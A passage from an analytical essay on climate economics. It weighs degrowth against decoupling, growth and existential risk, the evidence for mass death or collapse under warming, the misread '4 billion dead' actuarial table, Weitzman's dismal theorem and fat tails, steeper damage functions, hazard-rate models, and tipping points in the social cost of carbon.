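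Cutting emissions by three-quarters in 25 years means cutting them by 5.4 percent a year. If output grows by 2.3 percent a year, emissions per dollar of output have to fall by 7.5 percent a year, five times the rate assumed in DICE without new policy. If output stops growing, emissions per dollar still have to fall by 5.4 percent a year. Ending growth therefore lowers the required rate by less than a third, and the remaining decline has to come from cleaner energy.

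Degrowth writers would reply that they would cut the dirtiest activities first, such as flights and large cars, which would save more carbon than cutting all output evenly. The IPCC gives some support for this, estimating that changes in how people live, travel and eat could cut emissions from buildings, land transport and food by 40 to 70 percent by 2050. But much of that reduction comes from better-insulated homes, electric cars and public transport, which don't require a smaller economy.

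The main evidence against degrowth is absolute decoupling, in which emissions fall while output rises. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have roughly halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by about four-fifths. Some of the fall happened because Britain now imports goods it used to make, but its emissions have fallen even when imports are included. In *The 'climate Kuznets curve'*, Castle and Hendry (2026) use British data to argue that emissions follow fossil fuel use, not GDP, so an economy that ran entirely on clean electricity could grow without emitting more. They add that blaming growth turns people against the green transition.

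Hickel accepts that decoupling happens but thinks it is far too slow. In 2023, he and Jefim Vogel found that 11 rich countries had cut their emissions, including those from imports, while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. At that pace, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent. This is a strong argument for faster cuts, but past rates reflect weak policies and a time when clean energy was more expensive, so they are a poor guide to how fast emissions could fall.

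### Growth and the risk of total catastrophe

Growth might also affect the chance that civilisation ends altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this with a simple model of the yearly risk:

risk = k · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest for safety. The constant k scales the risk. When α is positive, more advanced technology is more dangerous. But if β is larger than α, a society can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all its new wealth into safety.

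In the model, a planner spends nothing on safety while people are poor, because each dollar of consumption matters too much. As people get richer, the planner spends more on safety, much as in Jones's work on growth and the value of life. Risk first rises and then falls. If η is above 1, it falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

With η at 1.5, growth of 2 percent and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. If technology stopped advancing, the risk would never reach zero, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually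 above zero and may be high.

The assumption that safety is affordable fits climate change well, since a 2°C limit costs a few percent of an economy that doubles. The assumption of a single planner fits badly, because a country that suffers 2 percent of the world's climate damage gains only $3.70 from avoiding a tonne of CO2 that does $185 of harm, however rich the country is. The model also assumes that policy responds to growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety improves on a fixed schedule, faster growth can raise the total risk, as it would if coal use grew faster while clean energy developed no sooner.

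The argument for passing quickly through dangerous years applies only partly to climate change. If yearly emissions depended only on the stage of technology, a world that went through the coal age twice as fast would emit half as much in total. But in the model, the danger falls as soon as people spend more on safety, whereas carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm for centuries. A society that becomes rich and careful in 2080 will therefore still face the warming from its earlier emissions.

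## Could climate change cause mass death or the collapse of societies?

Climate change may reduce the income of later generations by a few percent. Some scientists and campaigners fear that it could also kill a large share of those generations, or cause the collapse of the states and trade networks they rely on for food. These feared outcomes differ greatly in scale.

| Outcome | Deaths over a century | Average per year |
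|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions die | 50 million | 0.5 million |
| A billion die | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Half of humanity dies | 4 billion | 40 million |
| Extinction | everyone | |

About 60 million people die each year from all causes. The Lancet Countdown attributed 508,000 heat deaths to climate change in 2023, and a century at that rate would bring about 50 million deaths, before subtracting the deaths that milder winters prevent. A billion deaths over a century would require twenty times that rate.

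A society collapses when its state fails and its people quickly lose much of their wealth and many of their institutions, and do not recover them for a long time. Collapse often kills many people, but mass death and collapse can each happen without the other. Russian life expectancy fell by several years when the Soviet Union broke up, but most people survived. China's famine of 1959–61 killed around 30 million people, and the government stayed in power.

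### How likely is very high warming?

The answer depends on how much people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's central estimate is 3°C, with a 90 percent chance that the true value is between 2°C and 5°C, according to *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), a report by British actuaries. That leaves about a one in twenty chance that it is above 5°C.

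In the 2010s, many studies of climate damage used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which coal use grew about fivefold by 2100. Researchers often presented it as the path the world would follow without climate policy. Since then, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected ten years ago, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair. Climate modellers have now dropped their worst-case scenario as implausible, as Cockerill (2026) reports in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*.

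In Hausfather's runs, the central estimates of warming in 2100 are 4.7°C under the old top scenario, 3.3°C under the new one and 2.9°C under current policies. The probabilities in the table are based on these estimates and assume that warming in every scenario follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve for percentage differences) with the same proportional spread as the new top scenario.

| Scenario | Chance of more than 4°C in 2100 | More than 5°C | More than 6°C |
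|---|---|---|---|
| Top scenario of the previous set | 82% | 36% | 8% |
| Top scenario of the new set | 14% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Current policies | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The chance of more than 5°C of warming falls from about one in three under the old top scenario to about one in a thousand under current policies. Most of that drop comes from lower emissions, and the estimated range for climate sensitivity has changed much less. The smallest probabilities in the table are the least reliable, since a lognormal curve gives little probability to unexpected extremes. Warming will continue after 2100, which raises these chances.

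Trust, Bettis and colleagues think climate sensitivity may be near the top of the IPCC's range. Small particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight and have offset about 0.5°C of warming, and satellite data suggest they may have offset more. If so, greenhouse gases must have a stronger effect than scientists thought, because measured warming is the warming from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from particles. The actuaries conclude that the world will probably pass 2°C before 2050. This could happen without a high sensitivity, since the present rate of warming would bring the world to 2°C around 2048.

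### Heat that the body cannot survive

Sweat cools people less in humid air, so scientists combine heat and humidity into one measure, the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that several hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. They expected such conditions to begin at about 7°C of global warming and, at 11 to 12°C of warming, to cover the places where most people live.

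Researchers at Pennsylvania State University later found a lower limit. The body temperature of healthy young volunteers began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in hot, dry air. With that limit, warming of 2°C would be enough to expose billions of people in South Asia, eastern China and Africa to some hours of dangerous heat each year.

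Other researchers look at average temperatures. Spratt (2026), in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, cites a study in which up to 3.5 billion people would live outside the range of climates in which most people have lived for 6,000 years. In India, 1.2 billion people would live in the near-unlivable zone, as would 485 million in Nigeria.

Living in such a place is dangerous but not necessarily fatal. As Spratt notes, the Gulf states already have such heat and manage with air conditioning, desalinated water and imported food. Projections of heat deaths that allow for adaptation are therefore much lower than the number of people exposed. Even under high emissions, Carleton and colleagues project about 7 million deaths a year in 2100, fewer than the 10 million a year that would add up to a billion in a century.

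Protection that depends on electricity can also fail suddenly. In 2023 Brian Stone of the Georgia Institute of Technology and his colleagues modelled a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, during a blackout of several days, and estimated that about 13,000 people would die. Phoenix is a rich city where nearly every home has air conditioning, so poorer cities that come to rely on it could face the same danger with weaker grids.

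### Harvests failing together

One bad harvest rarely causes a global shortage, because other regions can export more. The danger is that several exporters' harvests fail in the same year. In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87 percent of maize exports, would each lose more than a tenth of their crop in one year. They put the chance at almost zero today, 7 percent a year at 2°C of warming and 86 percent at 4°C.

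This study assumed that farmers would keep growing the same varieties in the same places. In 2025 Andrew Hultgren and colleagues allowed for adaptation across six staple crops and found that each degree of warming lowers world production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day. Warming from today's 1.4°C to 2.8°C would therefore remove about 170 kilocalories. The world harvests about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, which contain roughly 3,400 kilocalories per person per day, more than people need. Over a third of this feeds animals, so losing even a fifth of the harvest need not cause starvation if people ate less meat and shared the grain.

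People do not usually share food that well. In 2007–08, several countries banned rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled although harvests were good. Spratt cites the Lancet Countdown's estimate that more heatwaves and droughts left 124 million more people short of food in 2023 than in a typical earlier year. Adaptation also can't easily prevent rice yields from dropping when temperatures exceed 35°C during flowering. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would probably need repeated harvest failures on several continents and governments that hoarded the remaining food. Researchers have estimated the chance of simultaneous failures but have no comparable evidence on how governments would behave.

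### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. Passing one could shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Meltwater and extra rain make the northern surface water less salty and lighter, so less of it sinks and the current weakens. A shutdown would cool northwestern Europe by several degrees and shift the tropical rains that farmers depend on. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a shutdown combined with 2.5°C of warming halves the land suitable for wheat and maize.

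Scientists disagree about how close the Atlantic circulation is to collapse. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from ocean temperature records that it could reach its tipping point around the middle of the century. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that it weakened but kept running in all 34 climate models they examined, even under extreme conditions. Climate models may overstate the circulation's stability, while the Ditlevsens' method relies on a short and indirect record. Spratt adds that a collapse would probably take about a century, which would give farmers time to adapt, though only to a limited extent.

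Tipping points could also set each other off. Trust, Saye and colleagues report that warming alone would probably tip the Amazon rainforest into savannah at about 3.5°C, but that 1.5 to 2°C may be enough if people clear more than 20 to 25 percent of the forest. They have already cleared about 17 percent. The forest holds at least as much carbon as 15 to 20 years of present emissions, and releasing all of it would add roughly 0.3°C of warming. That is serious but far from runaway warming. The same is true of melting ice sheets, which raise the sea over centuries. A billion deaths would require several tipping points to combine with failures in politics or trade.

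### War and failing states

Warming might kill more people through war than through heat. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel reviewed 60 studies and found that unusual heat or rainfall tends to increase violence. Warming of one standard deviation, an unusually large change for the place, typically increased conflict between groups by 14 percent. Critics objected that the review favored places with a history of conflict and studies that found an effect.

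In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts who had disagreed about the research on climate and conflict. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They put the chance that warming would substantially increase this risk at 13 percent for 2°C and 26 percent for 4°C. All of them thought that poverty, weak government and past conflict mattered more.

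Most civil wars kill thousands of people, not millions, so even a large increase in civil wars would not cause a billion deaths, but a nuclear war could. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to starve more than 2 billion people. Both countries depend on rivers that rise in the Himalayas, and both face extreme heat. But no study has measured how much warming changes the chance of a nuclear war between them, since they have never fought one.

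### Have researchers neglected the worst cases?

Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that extreme outcomes are dangerously under-studied. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They note that climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five mass extinctions. They argue that most research concentrates on low warming, partly because of the Paris targets and partly because scientists prefer not to sound alarmist. They propose studying how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could combine.

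Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks, and that many studies had already relied too heavily on implausible emissions. Both criticisms can be right, because hundreds of studies used RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, to project effects such as crop yields or heat deaths separately, while very few examined what would happen if a food shortage, a debt crisis and a border war came together. Historical collapses are a weak guide because ancient societies could rarely import food from another continent, but they also lacked the trade and banking links that can now carry a shock from one region to every other.

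### Will billions die?

Campaigners often say that 4 billion people will die if the world warms by 3°C. The number comes from *Planetary Solvency*, which Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) published with the University of Exeter. Its authors classify possible harms by severity:

| Severity | Deaths | Lost output | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | over 400 million | 5% or more | 1.5°C, after an overshoot |
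| Decimation | over 800 million | 10% or more | limited to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | over 2 billion | 25% or more | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | over 4 billion | 50% or more | 3°C or more |

Roger Hallam, who co-founded the campaign group Just Stop Oil, read across the last row of the table and presented 4 billion deaths as the insurance industry's forecast, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026). IFoA's page for *Planetary Solvency* now asks readers to take each column separately. Warming and deaths in the same row have the same severity rating, but that level of warming does not necessarily cause that many deaths. Trust, Saye and colleagues had left deaths out of their own risk assessment because there was so little research on large-scale loss of life. But the actuaries' one-page summary, IFoA's *Planetary Solvency: Risks and Recommendations*, invites the misreading by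 listing over 2 billion deaths and 2°C of warming together as "catastrophic impacts".

The source of the death thresholds is also unclear. The European Actuary's *Planetary Solvency* (2024) says that its table builds on *Climate Endgame*, but according to Spratt, Kemp has confirmed that he and his co-authors made no forecasts of deaths. The table probably draws on the definitions in *Climate Endgame*, which also use shares of the population.

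Hallam's campaign, 4 Billion Dead, says the world is on track for 3°C of warming by 2050. That would require warming of 0.65°C per decade, more than twice the present rate.

The actuaries predict a loss of half the world's GDP between 2070 and 2090 if governments do not act. The figure comes from a reverse stress test, in which the modeller chooses a temperature at which the economy would produce nothing and draws a curve from today's small losses to that point. Spratt reports that other choices give losses from 30 to 80 percent, so the 50 percent is largely an assumption. The actuaries also cited a 19 percent loss by 2050 from the *Nature* paper that its authors later retracted.

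The actuaries argue that prudent people should plan for the highest estimate and lower it as evidence arrives. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss that occurs once in 200 years, and the actuaries think the world should be at least as careful. This is a good reason to prepare for a 50 percent loss, but not evidence that it will happen.

In *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (2023), Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt estimate that roughly 2°C of warming would kill about a billion people, mostly poor, over about a century. They reviewed more than 180 articles and proposed the 1,000-ton rule, under which burning 1,000 tons of carbon kills one person in the future. They apply the rule to the roughly one trillion tons of carbon that would cause 2°C of warming. Their best case is 300 million deaths and their worst is 3 billion.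 In The Conversation, Pearce describes the rule as a scientific consensus. The New York Times columnist David Wallace-Wells disagrees and notes that more rigorous estimates are in the tens of millions.

The rule of one death per thousand tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide, implies only about twice as many deaths per tonne as Bressler's estimate of one per 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But his estimate is for one extra tonne emitted on top of all the others, and it counts deaths up to 2300. Deaths rise steeply with temperature, so the average tonne on the way to 2°C causes far fewer deaths. The curve in his first paper implies about 100,000 extra deaths a year at 2°C, or 10 million a century. Nearly all of the billion deaths the rule predicts at 2°C would therefore have to come from hunger, disease, displacement and war, where the evidence is weakest.

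Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, objects to all such claims. World output fell by 15 to 17 percent from 1929 to 1933, yet death rates in the United States fell at almost all ages, so a large economic loss does not imply a matching number of deaths. Climate losses are also measured against a growing economy. If income per person grows by 1.5 percent a year, losing half of it in 2080 would still leave people slightly richer than they are now. Katz-Rosene adds that future deaths depend on things nobody can know, such as access to cooling, new crops and whether countries cooperate. He also worries that people who think mass death is certain may see no point in acting.

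His example is a strong argument against converting lost GDP into deaths, but it is less reassuring for poor countries. The United States of the 1930s had more food than it could sell. In Bengal in 1943, two to three million people died when wartime inflation made rice unaffordable, although the harvest was not exceptionally small. Uncertainty also undermines a forecast of a billion deaths, but it does not rule out such a toll.

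How quickly people would die matters too. Spratt, who campaigns for faster climate action, calculates that 4 billion deaths by 2075 would mean 80 million a year, more than now die each year from all causes. He also doesn't find 2 billion deaths at 2°C of warming credible. He still thinks that billions could die in a plausible worst case, probably over centuries as the sea covers deltas and coastal cities. Each degree of warming may eventually raise the sea by 10 to 20 metres, but the fastest known rise is 3 to 5 metres a century, so people would have generations to move if other countries let them in.

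### Could warming end humanity?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which it never recovers. He says the estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. He found no known way for warming to kill everyone, since even extreme warming would leave cooler regions where people could live and farm. His estimate mainly reflects risks that scientists may have missed.

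In a 2022 report, John Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that estimate above 1 in 1,000. He still thinks warming is harmful. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* accepts that warming will probably kill many millions of people, but calls it misinformation to claim that it will kill everyone.

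Ord and Halstead largely agree about the physical science but differ on how much probability to assign to unknown dangers. Estimates of the indirect risk, such as warming making nuclear war more likely, also depend on guesses that nobody can test. Suppose warming raises the chance of a nuclear war this century from 10 to 10.5 percent, and such a war has a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation for good. Warming then adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of permanent collapse. If warming instead raises the chance of war from 10 to 12 percent, and such a war has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation for good, the added risk is 1 in 500.

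## Can a small chance of catastrophe outweigh everything else?

Economists usually compare a rare disaster with a sure loss by multiplying the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With the welfare formula that most climate models use, one very unlikely outcome can outweigh all the others. Even a 1 in 500 chance that warming ends civilisation could therefore count for more than heat deaths and lost harvests that are almost certain.

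Suppose people consume 1 unit a year and η is 2, so that welfare is −1/c. They face a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of their consumption. Welfare is −100 if the disaster happens and −1 if it doesn't, so the average is:

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−100) = −1.99

The gamble gives the same welfare as consuming 1/1.99, or about 0.50, for certain. It is therefore as bad as a sure loss of about half of all consumption, although the average loss is only about 1 percent.

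| Loss if the 1 percent chance comes true | Equally bad sure loss, η = 1 | Equally bad sure loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 6.7% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 8.8% | 99% |

At η = 2, the answer depends on whether a catastrophe would leave people with a hundredth or a thousandth of what they have now, and nobody has evidence about which it would be.

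### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman turned this sensitivity into a general result, which he called the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the uncertain response of the climate. If nothing amplified it, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. If such feedbacks have a combined strength f, the eventual warming is:

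S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

A feedback factor f of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming. If f is 0.5, warming is 2.4°C, but it is 4°C if f is 0.7 and 6°C if f is 0.8. So even if f is as likely to be below 0.6 as above it, warming could exceed 3°C by much more than it could fall short.

Weitzman averaged 22 studies and got a 5 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor f for carbon that warming releases from frozen and boggy soils, which raised the 7°C to 11.5°C. His rounded figures, which he called extremely crude, were a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries. The IPCC's estimate for a doubling is now lower, with a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C, and the same addition for soils would raise that 5°C to about 7°C.

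The argument also requires a fat tail, which means that the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Under a bell curve, which has a thin tail, the chance of an outcome at least three standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 740, and at six standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion. Under a power law, a common kind of fat tail, doubling the distance always divides the chance by the same number. If that number is 8 and the chance at three standard deviations is again 1 in 740, the chance at six is about 1 in 5,900.

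Weitzman showed that limited data produce a fat tail even when the true distribution is a bell curve. Researchers have to estimate the spread of the curve from a finite number of observations, so they can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. A sensible forecast averages over all the possible spreads, and the few very wide curves supply nearly all of its extreme outcomes. The tail of this average follows a power law:

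chance of a shock of size x ∝ x^−(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations, and k measures what researchers knew beforehand. More data make the tail thinner, but it never becomes as thin as a bell curve's, because rare disasters provide few observations.

A shock of size x cuts consumption to e^(−x) of its present level, which in the welfare formula raises the value of one more dollar to e^(ηx) times what it is now. That value grows exponentially while the probability of the shock falls only as a power of x, so beyond some point their product grows without limit. People should then be willing to give up any amount of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. This holds for every η above zero and every discount rate. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

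### How bad is the worst case?

The infinite result comes from outcomes that could not occur. With n + k = 50 and η = 2, the product only starts to grow once x passes 25, when consumption is about one seventy-billionth of today's. Everyone would have starved long before that. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, D, at which a person is no better off than dead:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

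The parameter λ is the value of a life divided by consumption. At η = 2, a λ of 100 limits the loss to 99 percent and a λ of 1,000 limits it to 99.9 percent. Weitzman took 100 from studies of the value of a statistical life, but he wanted λ to stand for the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, which he presumed to be much greater. People would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life if λ is 1,000, and 33 percent if λ is 100.

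Even the lower of these values may be too high for the people who would live through the disaster. It is the value of a whole life relative to one year's consumption, but a climate catastrophe would probably lower their consumption for the rest of their lives. Martin and Pindyck (2014) report in *Averting Catastrophes* that most studies value a life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. If λ is 6, the loss can't exceed 86 percent, and a 1 percent chance of that loss is as bad as a sure loss of about 6 percent. A much larger figure is justified only if the end of civilisation is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

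### What the critics accepted and rejected

Nordhaus replied in 2009 that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. *High impact, low probability?* (Dietz, 2011) recounts that Nordhaus also compared climate change with other remote dangers. Governments were then spending only a few million dollars a year on asteroid research, and they allowed work in biotechnology to continue despite its risks. If a tiny chance of catastrophe justified nearly any expense, societies would have to spend almost everything they have on preventing each of these dangers.

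Weitzman had expected the comparison. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to be confident that a huge impact is extremely unlikely, and he put the chance at thousands of times less than the 1 percent he gave 20°C of warming. For genetically modified crops, he argued that nature has already tried countless mutations, so an artificial one is unlikely to overrun wild plants. Nobody has a similar record of the atmosphere taking in this much carbon dioxide this fast. His point about missing evidence still stands, but 1 percent is now far too high for 20°C, so the gap between climate change and asteroids is smaller than he thought.

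In a 2011 article, Robert Pindyck objected that it made little sense for the welfare formula to let the value of an extra dollar rise without limit, and showed that the infinite result disappears once that value has a ceiling. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. If every loss beyond some point is equally bad, only the chance of passing that point matters, and that chance can be lower with a fat tail because more of the distribution lies near the middle. Pindyck did not conclude that governments should do little about emissions, since thin tails can also support a strict policy.

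Weitzman answered such objections by arguing that a ceiling replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the modeller puts the ceiling. Antony Millner largely agreed. In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* (2013), he sorted the criticisms into three groups: doubts that the theorem matters for cost-benefit analysis, doubts about the fat tails, and objections to the welfare formula. Millner found the first two formally valid against Weitzman's simple model but thought a richer model could meet them. He considered the third robust, though it leaves economists to decide how a society should value a catastrophe.

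Millner showed that a society can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if the harm to each person is limited. This can happen, for example, if the society gives more weight to people the worse off they are, and the weight has no upper limit.

Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much more caution his theorem justifies. People might learn that a catastrophe is coming and cut emissions in time, but the climate responds so slowly that they might learn too late. They might also spend heavily on clean energy that turns out to be partly unnecessary.

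### Fat tails in a climate model

Dietz tested these ideas in PAGE, the model Stern had used. He ran it 1,000 times to 2200, with fat tails for both the climate's response and how steeply damage rises with temperature. In one percent of the runs, the assumed warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was more than 14°C. Damage in PAGE includes a money value for harm to health and nature, so it can reach 100 percent of consumption while people still have goods to buy.

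| Share of runs in which damage reaches 100% of consumption by 2200 | Stern's distributions | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world, no climate policy | 0% | 5.9% |
| Whole world, greenhouse gases held near 550 parts per million | 0% | 1.3% |
| At least one region, no climate policy | 2.3% | 14.4% |

India and Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and Latin America were the most likely to lose everything, and most of the losses came after 2150. These shares are too large on present evidence, because of both the high emissions without policy and the very long tail of possible warming.

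Dietz then limited the loss to a chosen share of consumption. With Stern's values for δ and η, raising the limit from 75 percent to almost 100 percent increased the cost of climate change from 11.7 to 19.5 percent of present income. With the limit at 99 percent, raising δ from 0.1 to 1.5 percent cut the cost from 15.5 to 8.4 percent. Dietz concluded that discounting remains important as long as a catastrophe is unlikely, distant and limited in size.

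But Dietz's method makes this conclusion easier to reach. He measured the loss in each run as a percentage and then averaged the runs, so a run in which people lose everything counts as a loss of only 100 percent. In the example of a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent, this method gives a cost of about 1 percent, not 50 percent. If he had averaged welfare over all the runs first, the limit would have mattered much more, particularly at a high η.

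### A steeper damage function

The damage function affects the result as much as the tail does. Like Pindyck, Weitzman saw no good reason for the squared formula in models like DICE, and in 2012 he proposed a steeper alternative:

share of output lost = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

Without the last term, this is the damage function that DICE used at the time. Weitzman chose the last term so that output falls by half at 6°C of warming and by 99 percent at 12°C. He based the 12°C figure on Sherwood and Huber's work on deadly humid heat.

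| Warming | Loss in DICE at the time | Loss in Weitzman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The two curves hardly differ at 2°C, where economists have some evidence, so data can't easily show which is right. At 6°C, one curve gives a loss six times as large as the other.

The effect of Weitzman's function depends on emissions. Suppose warming in 2100 follows the lognormal curves used earlier to estimate the chance of extreme warming, and η is 2. Under current policies, with a central estimate of 2.9°C, the function raises the equivalent sure loss from 2.1 to 3.4 percent. Under the abandoned scenario that reached 4.7°C, it raises the loss from 5 to 29 percent. Slower growth in emissions has therefore removed most of the extra loss, at least until 2100.

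A fatter tail would make the expected loss infinite again. At η = 2, Weitzman's damage function makes the welfare loss grow with roughly the 6.75th power of temperature. His 2009 figures, a 5 percent chance of warming above 7°C and a 1 percent chance above 10°C, fit a power law with an exponent of about 4.5. The loss therefore grows faster than the probability falls, and the expected loss is infinite unless consumption has a floor.

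### A yearly chance of collapse

Other economists leave out the damage curve and give each year a small chance of collapse, called a hazard rate. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013), the hazard rate rises with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. After a collapse, living standards stay permanently at a fixed low level, and earlier generations' savings cannot raise them.

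The part of a hazard that people can't change acts like a higher δ, which weakens the case for cutting emissions. The part that emissions add strengthens that case by raising the cost of every tonne emitted.

A rough calculation shows how much strict climate policy would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified by that alone. Limiting warming to 2°C costs about 2 percent of output. If people value their lives at 100 times a year's consumption, they should pay that every year if it lowers the yearly chance that everyone dies by 0.02 percentage points, or about 2 points over a century. If they value their lives at 1,000 times a year's consumption, a reduction of 0.2 points over a century is enough. Toby Ord's estimate of the whole existential risk from climate change is half that, and John Halstead's is much lower. On their numbers, the risk of extinction doesn't justify the 2°C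 limit unless people also value the generations who would never live. The limit could still be worth its cost because of the other harm it prevents.

Bommier and colleagues also question how models treat the timing of a collapse. Compare a collapse that is certain to come in 100 years with one that is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 190. The standard formula adds up welfare over the years, so if δ is zero it ranks the two equally. Many people would prefer the first, because the second could leave them almost no good years. An alternative formula captures this preference:

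U = [1 − e^(−ε · total welfare before the collapse)] / ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people dislike gambles over when a collapse will happen. Each further good year adds less to U than the one before, so the gain from a late collapse doesn't make up for the loss from an early one.

Bommier and colleagues calibrated both versions to give the same interest rate and growth in a world without climate risk, so market data can't be used to choose between them. When emissions were allowed to raise the risk of catastrophe, switching to the alternative had about the same effect on policy as multiplying that risk by 100. They don't say which version is right. The alternative gives every generation equal weight, but it can favour policies that lower people's expected welfare to reduce the risk to society as a whole.

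### Tipping points and the social cost of carbon

Tipping points can add to warming or damage while the economy goes on, so modellers can include them in the social cost of carbon. In 2021 Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner combined published studies of eight tipping points in one model. Together the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, with a one in ten chance of more than doubling it. Most of the increase came from the release of methane under the sea floor and carbon in permafrost. A weaker Atlantic circulation slightly lowered the social cost of carbon, because it would cool some countries that are otherwise warming.

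Barrage and Nordhaus took DICE's 1 percent allowance for tipping points from this study. Steve Keen, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and others objected to its estimate that all eight tipping points together would reduce consumption by only about 1.4 percent even at 6°C of warming, which they could not reconcile with the climate science. The model includes only effects that had already been quantified, so it leaves out much of how changes in the ocean or monsoon would affect harvests and trade.

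A 2016 study by Yongyang Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek found a far larger effect. They added five tipping points to a version of DICE and let each one change the chance of the others. This raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 a tonne, and the best policy was to end emissions by the middle of the century. They assumed that each tipping point permanently lowers output, and took the probabilities from experts' judgements. They also assumed that people strongly dislike risk, and modelled this separately from attitudes to inequality between generations. In the usual formula, η represents both. Cai and Lontzek used the same approach in 2019 and found that uncertainty about economic growth also changes the social cost of carbon substantially.

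The difference between 25 percent and eightfold therefore comes partly from assumptions about physical damage and about how much people dislike risk. Cai and his colleagues also started from a much lower cost, so the same increase in dollars is larger in percentage terms.

### Which catastrophes should a society prevent?

Climate change is not the only danger, and paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves less money for the others. Martin and Pindyck ask which ones a society should prevent if it faces several. They measure the benefit of preventing each as the largest share of consumption, w, that people would give up forever to be rid of it, and the cost as the share that they actually have to give up, τ. They convert both into changes in welfare:

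B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the largest value of:

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

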